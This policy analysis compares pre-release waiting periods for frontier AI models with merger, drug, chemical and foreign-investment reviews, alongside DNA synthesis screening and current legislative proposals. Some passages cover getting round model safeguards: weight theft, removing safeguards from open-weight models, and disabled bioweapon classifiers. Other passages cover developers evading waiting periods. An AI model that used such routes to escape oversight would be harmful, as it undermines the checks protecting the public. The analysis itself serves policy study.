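The White House issued a new US DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that required it, but the policy doesn't yet apply in full. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders.

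The same buyers must get benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, from certified suppliers. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so a model released in January 2027 would be available for nine months before then. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

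Suppliers have already had trouble with an earlier set of rules. The screening standard was due to change on 13 October from whether a sequence resembles a listed danger to what the sequence does. The new standard is better for AI-redesigned sequences, which may look unfamiliar. But the government had not issued its promised guidance eleven days before the deadline, as Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

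Two bills in Congress would close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate version, S. 3741, in January 2026 as the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would require all companies selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version, with binding rules within a year of enactment. Even if that version became law in March 2027, the rules might not arrive until March 2028.

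Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law might lead foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty, because they would want to keep access to the American market. She also describes initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

### Safeguards on the model or standing defences

The main argument for concentrating on the model is timing. If officials learn of a dangerous model 30 days before its release, they can't finish a vaccine or pass a screening law, but they can ask the developer to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. The developer can also watch for misuse after launch. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological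 weapons*.

Supporters of standing measures reply that such safeguards protect only one developer's model, and only while they work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also conceded in June that a sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Screening applies regardless of which model an attacker has used.

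How safeguards and universal screening compare depends on when an unprotected equivalent arrives. Suppose a new model would cause one unit of expected biological harm per year if nothing prevented it, and an open-weight equivalent follows after 120 days. Suppose also that safeguards stop 80 per cent of the harm until then and none afterwards, while universal screening stops half.

| Measure | Harm avoided in the first year | In each later year |
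|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay alone | 0.08 | 0 |
| Safeguards alone | 0.26 | 0 |
| Screening already in force | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screening law passed on release day, in force a year later | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safeguards, with screening already in force | 0.63 | 0.50 |

On these invented figures, a government without universal screening should ask for safeguards on the next model, because a new screening law would come too late for that release. Over several years, though, the law would avoid far more harm. The first-year ranking also depends on how soon an open-weight equivalent appears. If none appeared for a year, safeguards would avoid 0.80 units of harm in that year, more than screening would. Screening does nothing against chemical weapons, or against an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA.

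The combined figure supports the layered approach in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra about her strategy for using several defences together. A delay is also worth more if the developer uses it to add safeguards that the model would otherwise lack. In the example, 30 days of delay followed by 90 days of safeguards would avoid

(30 + 0.8 × 90) ÷ 365 = 0.28 units,

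more than three times as much as the delay alone.

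## Waiting periods in other industries

A 30-day delay is more useful if officials know beforehand how to use it, and agencies in other fields have decades of practice with such delays. In a waiting period, also called a standstill, a company tells the agency what it plans to do, and the law forbids it to go ahead for a fixed number of days. The 30 days under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, are voluntary, and a developer can shorten or decline them.

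The length of a waiting period is a poor guide to how strict it is. Two laws may both set 90 days, but one lets the company proceed on day 91 if the agency hasn't answered, while the other makes it keep waiting.

### Six periods compared

American companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker of a moderately risky medical device usually files a "510(k)" notification, named after a section of the food and drug law, arguing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

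The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the European Union, Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send draft technical rules for products or online services to the European Commission and wait three months before adopting them.

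| Regime and first period | What must be filed | Does silence mean permission? | Can the clock stop? | Power at the end | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers, 30 days | Details of the deal and the businesses, some internal documents | Yes | A request for more information extends the wait | Ask a court to block the deal | About 30 days for most, months after a request |
| Drug trials, 30 days | Trial plan, animal data, manufacturing details | Yes | A "clinical hold" stops the trial until the FDA lifts it | Impose or keep the hold | 30 days, unless there is a hold |
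| Medical devices, 90 days | Comparison with a device on sale, test results | No | Yes, while the company answers questions | Refuse clearance | Can exceed 90 calendar days, because the company's time doesn't count |
| New chemicals, 90 days | Identity, uses and volume of the chemical, existing safety data | No, since 2016 | Yes, if the company agrees; the EPA can also add up to 90 days | Restrict, require tests or prohibit | Usually over 90 days, often over a year |
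| Foreign investment, 45 days | Details of the deal, the investor and the business | No | Yes, when government funding lapses | Impose conditions; the President can prohibit | Median of 45 days, or 91 with an investigation |
| EU draft technical rules, three months | The draft and the reasons for it | Yes | No, but objections can extend the wait, usually to six months | Postpone the rule further if EU legislation is planned | At least three months, except in urgent cases |

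The rows on mergers, drugs, devices and EU rules give the legal periods as they stood in 2025.

A drug company can start its trial if the regulator doesn't object within 30 days, but it may give the drug only to a limited number of volunteers under medical supervision. It needs a separate and much longer review before it can sell the drug. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer give its model to a few monitored partners after 30 days, but not release it to the public until later.

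The device rule depends on comparing a new device with a familiar one. Reviewers ask what has changed and whether the change raises new safety questions. They could ask the same about a new version of an AI model, provided they had tested the old one properly and small changes didn't add up to a large one over several versions.

The EU rule shows that a standstill can work without a veto. The Commission usually can't forbid a national rule, but under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule if the government failed to notify the Commission of the draft.

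### Mergers: a short period that sorts

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, companies notified the two American agencies of 2,006 transactions, according to the FTC. During the first 30 days, staff look for signs that a deal would reduce competition, such as two companies selling the same product to the same customers. If they find none, they can let the period run out. Otherwise they can send a "second request" for far more documents and data. The companies then can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, unless the agency finishes its review sooner.

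The agencies sent 41 second requests that year, the National Law Review reports. The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts the rate at 2.1 per cent, down from 3 per cent the year before. It counts only the 1,944 transactions for which the agencies had authority to make a second request.

Some of those deals still took longer than 30 days. An acquirer can withdraw and resubmit its filing, which gives staff another 30 days without a second request. Companies do this when they think a few more weeks of discussion will settle the matter.

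An investigation after a second request takes much longer. The law firm Akin (2026) found that some investigations that ended in late 2025 had lasted about eight months. It later reported that investigation times were still falling in 2026. The agencies publish the outcomes of relatively few investigations, so Akin also collects outcomes that the companies announce.

The average wait stays short because so few deals reach the second stage. If T₁ is the first period, q the share of cases that go further and T₂ the extra time they take, the average is

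M = T₁ + q × T₂.

Every deal has a first waiting period of 30 days, and the 2.1 per cent that the agencies investigate take another 210 days, so the average wait, M, is about 34 days. If the agencies investigated every deal, the average would be 240 days and staff would have 47 times as many investigations.

The agencies can identify the difficult deals within the 30 days, but they need the extension to decide what to do about them. Even then, they have to persuade a court to block a merger. The two agencies took 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025. Of the FTC's eight, three were lawsuits, three were settlements that it published for comment, and two ended when the companies abandoned their deals before a lawsuit began.

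The 98 per cent is the share of deals that staff let through, and some of those may have raised prices later, so the figure doesn't prove that the agencies sort accurately. The agencies can still challenge a merger after the waiting period expires, so a mistake in the first 30 days isn't final. One of the FTC's eight actions concerned a deal that nobody had reported under the act.

The agencies can also end the wait early. The FTC lists deals for which they did so in official notices such as *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025). The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and restored it four years later, the American Action Forum reports. During the suspension, even companies with an obviously harmless deal had to wait the full 30 days. The longer wait added no scrutiny of those deals, so a 30-day waiting period burdens companies less if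 it allows early termination.

### Foreign investment: stopping and restarting the clock

CFIUS has a similar two-stage process, but its first stage clears far fewer cases. It has 45 days to review a deal and can then investigate for up to 45 more, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to decide, so the whole process can take up to 120 days.

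In its report for 2025, CFIUS counts 207 full notices, of which 114, or 55 per cent, went on to an investigation. The share is high partly because full notices are the harder cases. Companies with simpler deals can use a short form, called a declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. It cleared 92 of 140 declarations that year and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Filing is also voluntary for most deals, and a company has little reason to file when a deal plainly raises no security concern.

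The official time limits leave out part of the wait. CFIUS's review period begins only when it accepts a notice as complete. In 2025 it took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 to accept the formal notice, which adds up to nearly two calendar weeks, and companies also need time to revise the draft. Checking for completeness first protects the agency, because otherwise a company could file half the information and use up the review period while officials asked for the rest.

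Companies can also restart the 90-day period by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of those. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) calculates that companies withdrew and refiled 18 per cent of notices in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025. A company that withdraws its notice at the end of the investigation and refiles the next day could wait 180 days for an answer. It presumably accepts this because the likely alternative is a prohibition. For one notice in four, 90 days were too few, and the official count doesn't include the extra time that the companies and the committee gained through refiling.

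Lapses in government funding also stop the clock. Suppose CFIUS had accepted a notice on 1 September 2025. It would have used 30 of its 45 days by the end of the month. Government funding then lapsed for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, so the review would have ended on 27 November, 88 days after it began. The official figure would still be 45 days because, as Clifford Chance points out, the statistics count only the days on which the clock was running. The lapses that affected notices filed in 2025 stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total.

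An agency that reviewed AI models would have to decide whether the waiting period continues during a government shutdown. Pausing it might delay a harmless model by six weeks. If it continued and the agency's failure to respond counted as approval, a dangerous model could be released while the testers were on unpaid leave. A law could avoid both problems by keeping the reviewers at work during a shutdown, as the government already does for some security staff.

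Through its Known Investor Pilot Program, CFIUS is trying to save review time by collecting detailed information from foreign investors before they propose a particular deal. The standing agreements between AI developers and the testing institutes have a similar purpose.

### New chemicals: a 90-day period that usually takes longer

Anyone who wants to manufacture a new chemical in the United States has to notify the EPA first. Until 2016, a company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that under this system the agency made a formal risk determination for about 20 per cent of submissions and "dropped" the other 80 per cent from further review, after which the companies could sell the chemicals. This resembles merger review, in which regulators look briefly at every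 filing and examine a minority more closely.

Congress then changed the default in the 2016 amendments, so that a company may not start until the EPA has made a determination, however long that takes. The review period stayed at 90 days, but the EPA now had to make a determination for every chemical, about five times as many as before. The law took effect on 22 June 2016, the day President Obama signed it, so the agency had no transition period in which to hire staff or write procedures. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) notes that several hundred chemicals were already at some stage of review when the law took effect.

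*EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 per cent of the time from 2017 to 2022. The EPA can extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it had done so only once, after a partial government shutdown in 2019, and mostly finished late without an extension.

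By 2026, little had changed. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May, of which 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. The same page also gives a slightly different count of 409 out of 446. The council represents chemical companies and wants faster approvals, but its figures are consistent with the EPA's own. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, put the whole backlog, including applications for exemptions, at 571 on 1 June, only 13 fewer than in January.

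The EPA's figures also allow a rough estimate of the wait. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average time in the queue is the number of open cases divided by the number completed per year. On 1 April 2025, the EPA had 427 open notices, and it had completed 216 in the previous fiscal year:

427 ÷ 216 ≈ 2 years.

To get the average down to 90 days at the same rate of work, the EPA could have only

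216 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 53

notices open at any time, about an eighth of the actual number. The backlog can therefore persist even when fewer chemicals arrive. Companies submitted 450 notices in fiscal 2017 and 192 in fiscal 2024. But from 2021 to 2023 the EPA received 666 and completed only 476, which added 190 to the queue.

The EPA mainly blames a lack of money and staff. Its funding for this work stayed about level for six years after the law changed, and officials told GAO auditors that implementing the amendments was like "building an airplane as they fly it". The GAO agreed that staffing mattered but also faulted the agency for not planning its workforce. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that a second GAO report, in January 2025, came closer to the industry's view by criticising the lack of a standardised review process. The GAO found that the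 EPA's new chemicals division still hadn't adopted a systematic way to manage its performance by February 2026.

Both explanations seem right. Good management alone would not have let the same staff do five times the work, but an agency that gets more money without a standard process may spend much of it on inconsistent reviews. More money doesn't seem to be coming. Congress extended the EPA's authority to charge companies for reviews only until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) reports that the agency's workforce is about 20 per cent smaller than it was under President Biden.

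The companies cause some of the delay. For 136 of the 427 open notices, the EPA was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. Companies also change their plans after filing. If a company raises its production volume, for instance, more of the chemical may escape into the environment, so the EPA has to redo its assessment. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments it completed were rework of this kind.

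Once the EPA decides, it rarely refuses. From June 2016 to April 2025, it completed 2,267 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, at least until the company supplies more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A federal appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 prohibitions. The review matters mainly for the restrictions it imposes, such as a limit on how much of a chemical a company may make. Many chemicals now come with conditions that the old system might not have imposed, which could count as a success. But the longest waits usually end in some form of approval, and a faster agency could impose the same conditions without the delay.

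The EPA also has a faster review for companies that plan to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. They can apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA is supposed to decide on within 30 days. This and similar exemptions account for more than half of all applications. The EPA misses the 30-day deadline too, but a shorter review is sensible because a small amount of a chemical can do less damage and is easier to control. A limited release through an API might justify a shorter wait for the same reasons, but published weights would not, because nobody can limit the number of copies.

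### Who bears the cost of a slow agency

When an agency can't keep up with its reviews, who suffers depends on what happens if it misses a deadline. Suppose ten AI models a year need a review and the agency has the staff for six. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, four models a year reach the public unreviewed. If they must wait for approval, four models are still waiting at the end of the first year and eight at the end of the second.

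Each rule also gives the agency and the companies different incentives. Under default permission, the agency must act before the deadline, so it has a strong reason to review the riskiest cases first. But a company benefits if officials are slow, so it has no reason to help them. Under default refusal, the company has a strong reason to file complete information, but the product stays off the market if the agency misses its deadline. The EPA's record suggests that a deadline alone won't make an agency act quickly under this rule.

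A long queue would hurt an AI developer more than a chemical company. A new solvent may sell for decades, so a two-year delay costs its maker part of the profit. A leading AI model may have a stronger successor within months, so a two-year wait would amount to a ban. But a developer can't recall published weights, whereas a chemical company can stop making a product that turns out to be harmful. The case for default refusal is therefore stronger for open-weight releases than for API models, though the delay could ruin the developer in both cases.

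Merger law is a reasonable compromise between the two defaults. A deal can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within the first 30 days, but staff can extend the wait by asking for more information. Because an extension requires this request, the agency can't hold up a deal through neglect. After the request, the wait is longer if the company is slow to answer.

### How far the comparison holds

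Reviewers in these fields have advantages that AI testers lack, and the first is agreement about methods. The EPA keeps a public list of accepted ways to test chemicals without animals and added 13 to it in June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. A company can therefore check which tests the agency currently accepts. AI testers have no comparable list for hacking or biological weapons, which is partly why the British and American hacking tests of o1 gave such different results.

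Without settled tests, an agency can't easily tell whether a filing is complete. CFIUS can return a notice that leaves out the investor's owners. An AI agency could return one that leaves out the training compute, but it would struggle to prove that a developer hadn't tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

AI models also change faster than the products these regimes cover. A chemical stays the same after the EPA clears it, whereas Mistral's Large 4 changed noticeably between its preview and the release of its weights. Nearly a third of the EPA's recent assessments were rework even though the chemicals hadn't changed, so an agency reviewing unfinished models could expect to redo a good deal of its testing. It could require developers to freeze a model at filing, but improvements would then take longer to arrive.

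For the same reason, clearance should mean less for a model than for an investment. A deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbor", meaning the government won't review it again unless, for instance, the companies misstated something or broke an agreement. A similar promise to an AI developer would have to end with the next significant round of training, and would need a definition of "significant".

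Whether an agency keeps up with its reviews depends more on having enough reviewers for its caseload than on their experience. No AI institute has anything like the FTC's almost five decades of reviewing merger notifications, but that difference matters less than it appears. The EPA had been reviewing new chemicals for about four decades when its duties grew in 2016, and it still fell behind. CAISI, with its small budget, would also have too few reviewers from the first day of a compulsory scheme.

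The number of cases is where AI compares best, though it also limits what the merger statistics can prove. Suppose five developers each release four powerful models a year. If 2.1 per cent of those 20 models needed a closer look, as with mergers, the agency would investigate one about every two and a half years. If the share were 55 per cent, as at CFIUS, it would investigate 11 a year. The second figure seems more realistic, because a threshold that catches only the most capable models has already removed the easy cases. With a first period of 30 days and 60 extra days for an investigation,

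M = 30 + 0.55 × 60 = 63 days.

The agency would then need staff who could handle an investigation almost every month. A broader threshold would cover more harmless models and make the first period look more efficient, but the agency would still have the same difficult models to investigate.

AI testers can copy the product and run many tests at once, which is a large advantage. Animal studies can take months or years, and running more of them doesn't make them faster. A merger investigation can go only as fast as lawyers can read documents and interview customers. AI testers can also examine the model themselves, while the EPA depends heavily on what the company tells it about a chemical.

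Parallel testing doesn't shorten the work people must do, such as interpreting results, running laboratory trials and deciding how much risk is acceptable. An AI agency could probably sort models within 30 days if it had its tests ready, and it might need much less time for hacking. For models that might help someone build a biological weapon, it would need extensions at least as often as CFIUS does.

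## Mandatory waiting periods and the race to release

Congress could require AI developers to wait before each release, as it already requires merging companies and drug makers to do. Besides giving officials time, the wait might slow the race between developers. The argument is that each company would like to test its next model for longer but fears that a rival will launch first, and a rule that applied to every company would remove that fear.

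Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued after the November 2026 elections that the race has to slow while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. He added that the companies want this time. But he was talking about slower development, and a waiting period before release need not slow development.

### A race between two developers

Suppose developer A finishes a model on day 0 and developer B finishes a comparable one G days later. The law makes each wait T days after filing, and each files on the day it finishes. A launches on day T and B on day G + T, so A's lead is

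(G + T) − T = G.

If two competing companies face the same waiting period, both launches are delayed equally and their order stays the same. Development need not slow either, because researchers can keep working during the wait. With a one-month wait, a company that finishes a model every 120 days still launches one every 120 days, but the public gets each model a month later.

A rough value for G is about 49 days, the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. This isn't exactly one company's lead over another, since a company can overtake its own model. A 14-day wait is about 29 per cent of 49 days, a 30-day wait is about 61 per cent, and a 90-day wait is nearly twice as long.

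| Case | A launches | B launches | A's lead in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 |
| Both wait 30 days | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 |
| Both wait 90 days | Day 90 | Day 139 | 49 |
| Only A waits 30 days | Day 30 | Day 49 | 19 |
| Both wait 30 days, and officials add 60 for A | Day 90 | Day 79 | −11 |
| Both file 30 days before they finish | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 |

The 61 per cent therefore matters when the waits are unequal. If everyone waits the same length of time, A keeps its seven weeks at the top whether T is 30 or 90.

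### When a wait would slow development

A mandatory wait could slow development by delaying revenue. If a company's sales triple every year and all its launches come 30 days late, its sales on any given date are 3^(−30/365), or about 91 per cent, of what they would have been. A company that pays for research out of sales would then have about 9 per cent less to spend. But investors may cover the difference. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and a company with that much backing can probably survive a month without a new product.

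A wait could also reduce the reward for speed by letting a rival catch up. In the table, this happens when only A has to wait, or when officials extend A's wait because of a worrying test result. A might then spend less on being first, but B would have a better chance of winning and might spend more, so their total spending on speed could rise or fall.

A government can most dependably slow development by accepting a filing only after the developer has finished its safety work. If the extra work takes a tenth of a company's research staff and computing power, a 120-day cycle becomes about 133 days (120 ÷ 0.9). The filing requirement causes this slowdown, so a government could get it even with a waiting period of zero days.

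Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a compatible result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. If they know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

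s = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to win.

With a gap of Δ = 0.2 between the teams and e = 0.5, the level of precautions, s, is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. An equal wait for both teams changes neither the gap nor the risk. An unequal wait that lets the second team halve the gap raises the risk to 80 per cent. A rule that requires both teams to take precautions of at least 0.7 cuts it to 30 per cent or less. The leader could raise its precautions to 0.9 without losing, because its rival could no longer overtake it by going below 0.7.

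In the race model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A government that published filings during a waiting period could therefore make the race more dangerous, so filings should probably stay confidential until launch. The model only partly applies, because it describes a single race with one winner, while developers today launch several times a year and usually get another chance.

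### Ways around a wait, and what it costs to close them

A developer could file before its model is finished. In the last row of the table, both companies file 30 days early and launch on the days they would have chosen without the rule, while officials test an unfinished model. Congress could prevent this by starting the clock only when the developer freezes the model, and restarting it after any significant change. The public would then get models with a month less training, which can be a real loss when a model is improving as fast as Mistral's Large 4 did before its release. The law would also have to let companies improve safeguards without restarting the clock. Otherwise a company that found a weakness on day 25 would have a reason to hide it, because fixing it would mean waiting another 30 days.

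Developers could also avoid filing by splitting a large update into small ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, partly addresses this. According to the text published by Trahan's office, a model's compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, but not which updates would need a new filing.

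A waiting-period law could require developers to add up all changes since the last version that officials reviewed. A company that makes six updates a year, each using 4 per cent of the original training compute, would never file if only single updates above 10 per cent counted. If the same threshold applied to the running total, the company would file after the third and sixth updates. With five such developers, the agency would get ten more cases a year, some of them trivial. Compute is also a poor measure of what an update does, so testers would have to keep the last reviewed version and compare the new one with it.

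A wait also makes internal use more attractive. The company can't sell the new model for 30 days, but it can use the model to write code for the next one. In a 120-day cycle, the next model is a quarter finished by the time the public gets the current one, and outsiders learn what the company has a month later. This matters most if AI systems do much of the research, because a wait before release doesn't slow that research.

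Congress could require developers to file before they start using a model internally and let the 30 days run during that use. A company that already tries out its models in-house for a month would lose no time, but officials would see an earlier version, and someone would need access to the company to verify when internal use began. Forbidding internal use during the wait would slow development more and would stop a company's safety researchers from studying the model unless the law exempted them. Companies could easily use a research exemption to cover other work.

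Developers not covered by the rule gain the time that covered developers lose. Against a close rival that doesn't have to wait, a 30-day wait uses up 30 of the 49 days. Against open-weight models that trail by about four months, it leaves roughly 90 of 120 days. A 30-day rule for American companies therefore wouldn't usually put a Chinese open-weight model in front, but a 90-day wait with a 60-day extension would.

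One remedy is to apply the waiting period to everyone who supplies a sufficiently capable model to the American market, regardless of nationality or size. Small developers would bear costs they can less easily afford, and the government still couldn't prevent downloads from a foreign site. The wait could instead end early if an equivalent model is already public. But officials would have to judge equivalence within days, and one careless release would free all the other developers from waiting.

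### What the current proposals contain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators may learn about a model early, but they don't delay its release. Coordination on pace could include agreed waits, though competitors who agree on when to release products risk breaking antitrust law, a problem that a statute requiring the waits would avoid.

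Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI carries on, according to a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quote. Amodei rejected the idea. In the two-developer example, such a stop would be a wait with no end date that applies only to A, and B would catch up within seven weeks.

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill, which contains no general waiting period. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish reports on new ones and submit to regular outside review. The Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1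 billion in damage. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not impose a general waiting period either. It would require a transparency report "before or when" a developer deploys a new model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so like the state laws it guarantees no lead time. But the bill would create an emergency power that could work like a waiting period for a single model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for another 90 days on a final written finding, for a total of 135 days. The Secretary could renew the order only after a new finding.

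Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the update adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say it expands incident reporting and requires disclosures and audits of such work. Neither account mentions a waiting period. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

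California's proposals come from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September, two years after he vetoed a bill with similar provisions, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

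None of this sets a number of days between filing and release. But if a developer had to pass mandatory testing before launching, it would have to wait as long as the auditor took. The published accounts of the report don't specify whether a developer could launch before passing. A statute should specify this, because a slow auditor could otherwise delay a model indefinitely.

A cap on self-improvement is more likely than a waiting period to slow the race. Hashim and colleagues mention a related limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research and development. If progress were proportional to research compute, cutting that share from 60 per cent to 30 would double the time to the next model. Companies could use the rest of their computing power to serve customers, so they would lose less revenue than under a ban on releases. But officials would need to distinguish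 research from other computing, which is difficult when the same chips are used for both.

The proposal closest to a mandatory waiting period is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems, which today's leading models arguably have. Because the pause would apply directly to development, it would slow the race unless developers in other countries overtook American ones. Opponents of regulation could prolong the pause by blocking the creation of the agency.

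| Proposal | Fixed wait before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | No | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Court order |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | Emergency order, 45 then 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | None reported | Not described in the two accounts |
| California's recommendations | No, but required testing could delay a release | Immediate shutdown order |
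| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No fixed length | Pause until an agency exists |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, voluntary access for up to 30 days | None |

Most leading proposals in the debate about slowing AI down rely on audits and reports, with a power to intervene in an emergency. None would impose a fixed waiting period on every powerful model.

### Prospects in Washington and Sacramento

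The White House opposes binding limits. CalMatters reported in September that President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". His administration has still imposed waits, including 13 days when only approved partners could use GPT-5.6.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and Democrats could plausibly win over the four Republican senators they would need, since several Republicans want action on AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many. He sees better chances for less contested measures, such as incident reporting, and for provisions attached to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

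California may act sooner. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on 7 December, which leaves it 16 days. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations from January. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Putting a law into force faster normally requires a two-thirds vote.

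### Legal limits on a compulsory wait

A developer would probably challenge a waiting period as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, nevertheless think approval rules for AI models can survive such a challenge. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

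Mark and Scher draw partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export licences for an encryption program. The district court treated the program's source code as speech because researchers use it to communicate with one another. By their account, the appeals court did not extend this treatment to object code, which only instructs a machine. Model weights are at least as hard for a person to read as object code. But *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, and Mark and Scher accept that the protection of software remains an open question.

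If the First Amendment does apply, they expect courts to treat limits on API access or open release as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the government follows the right procedures. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

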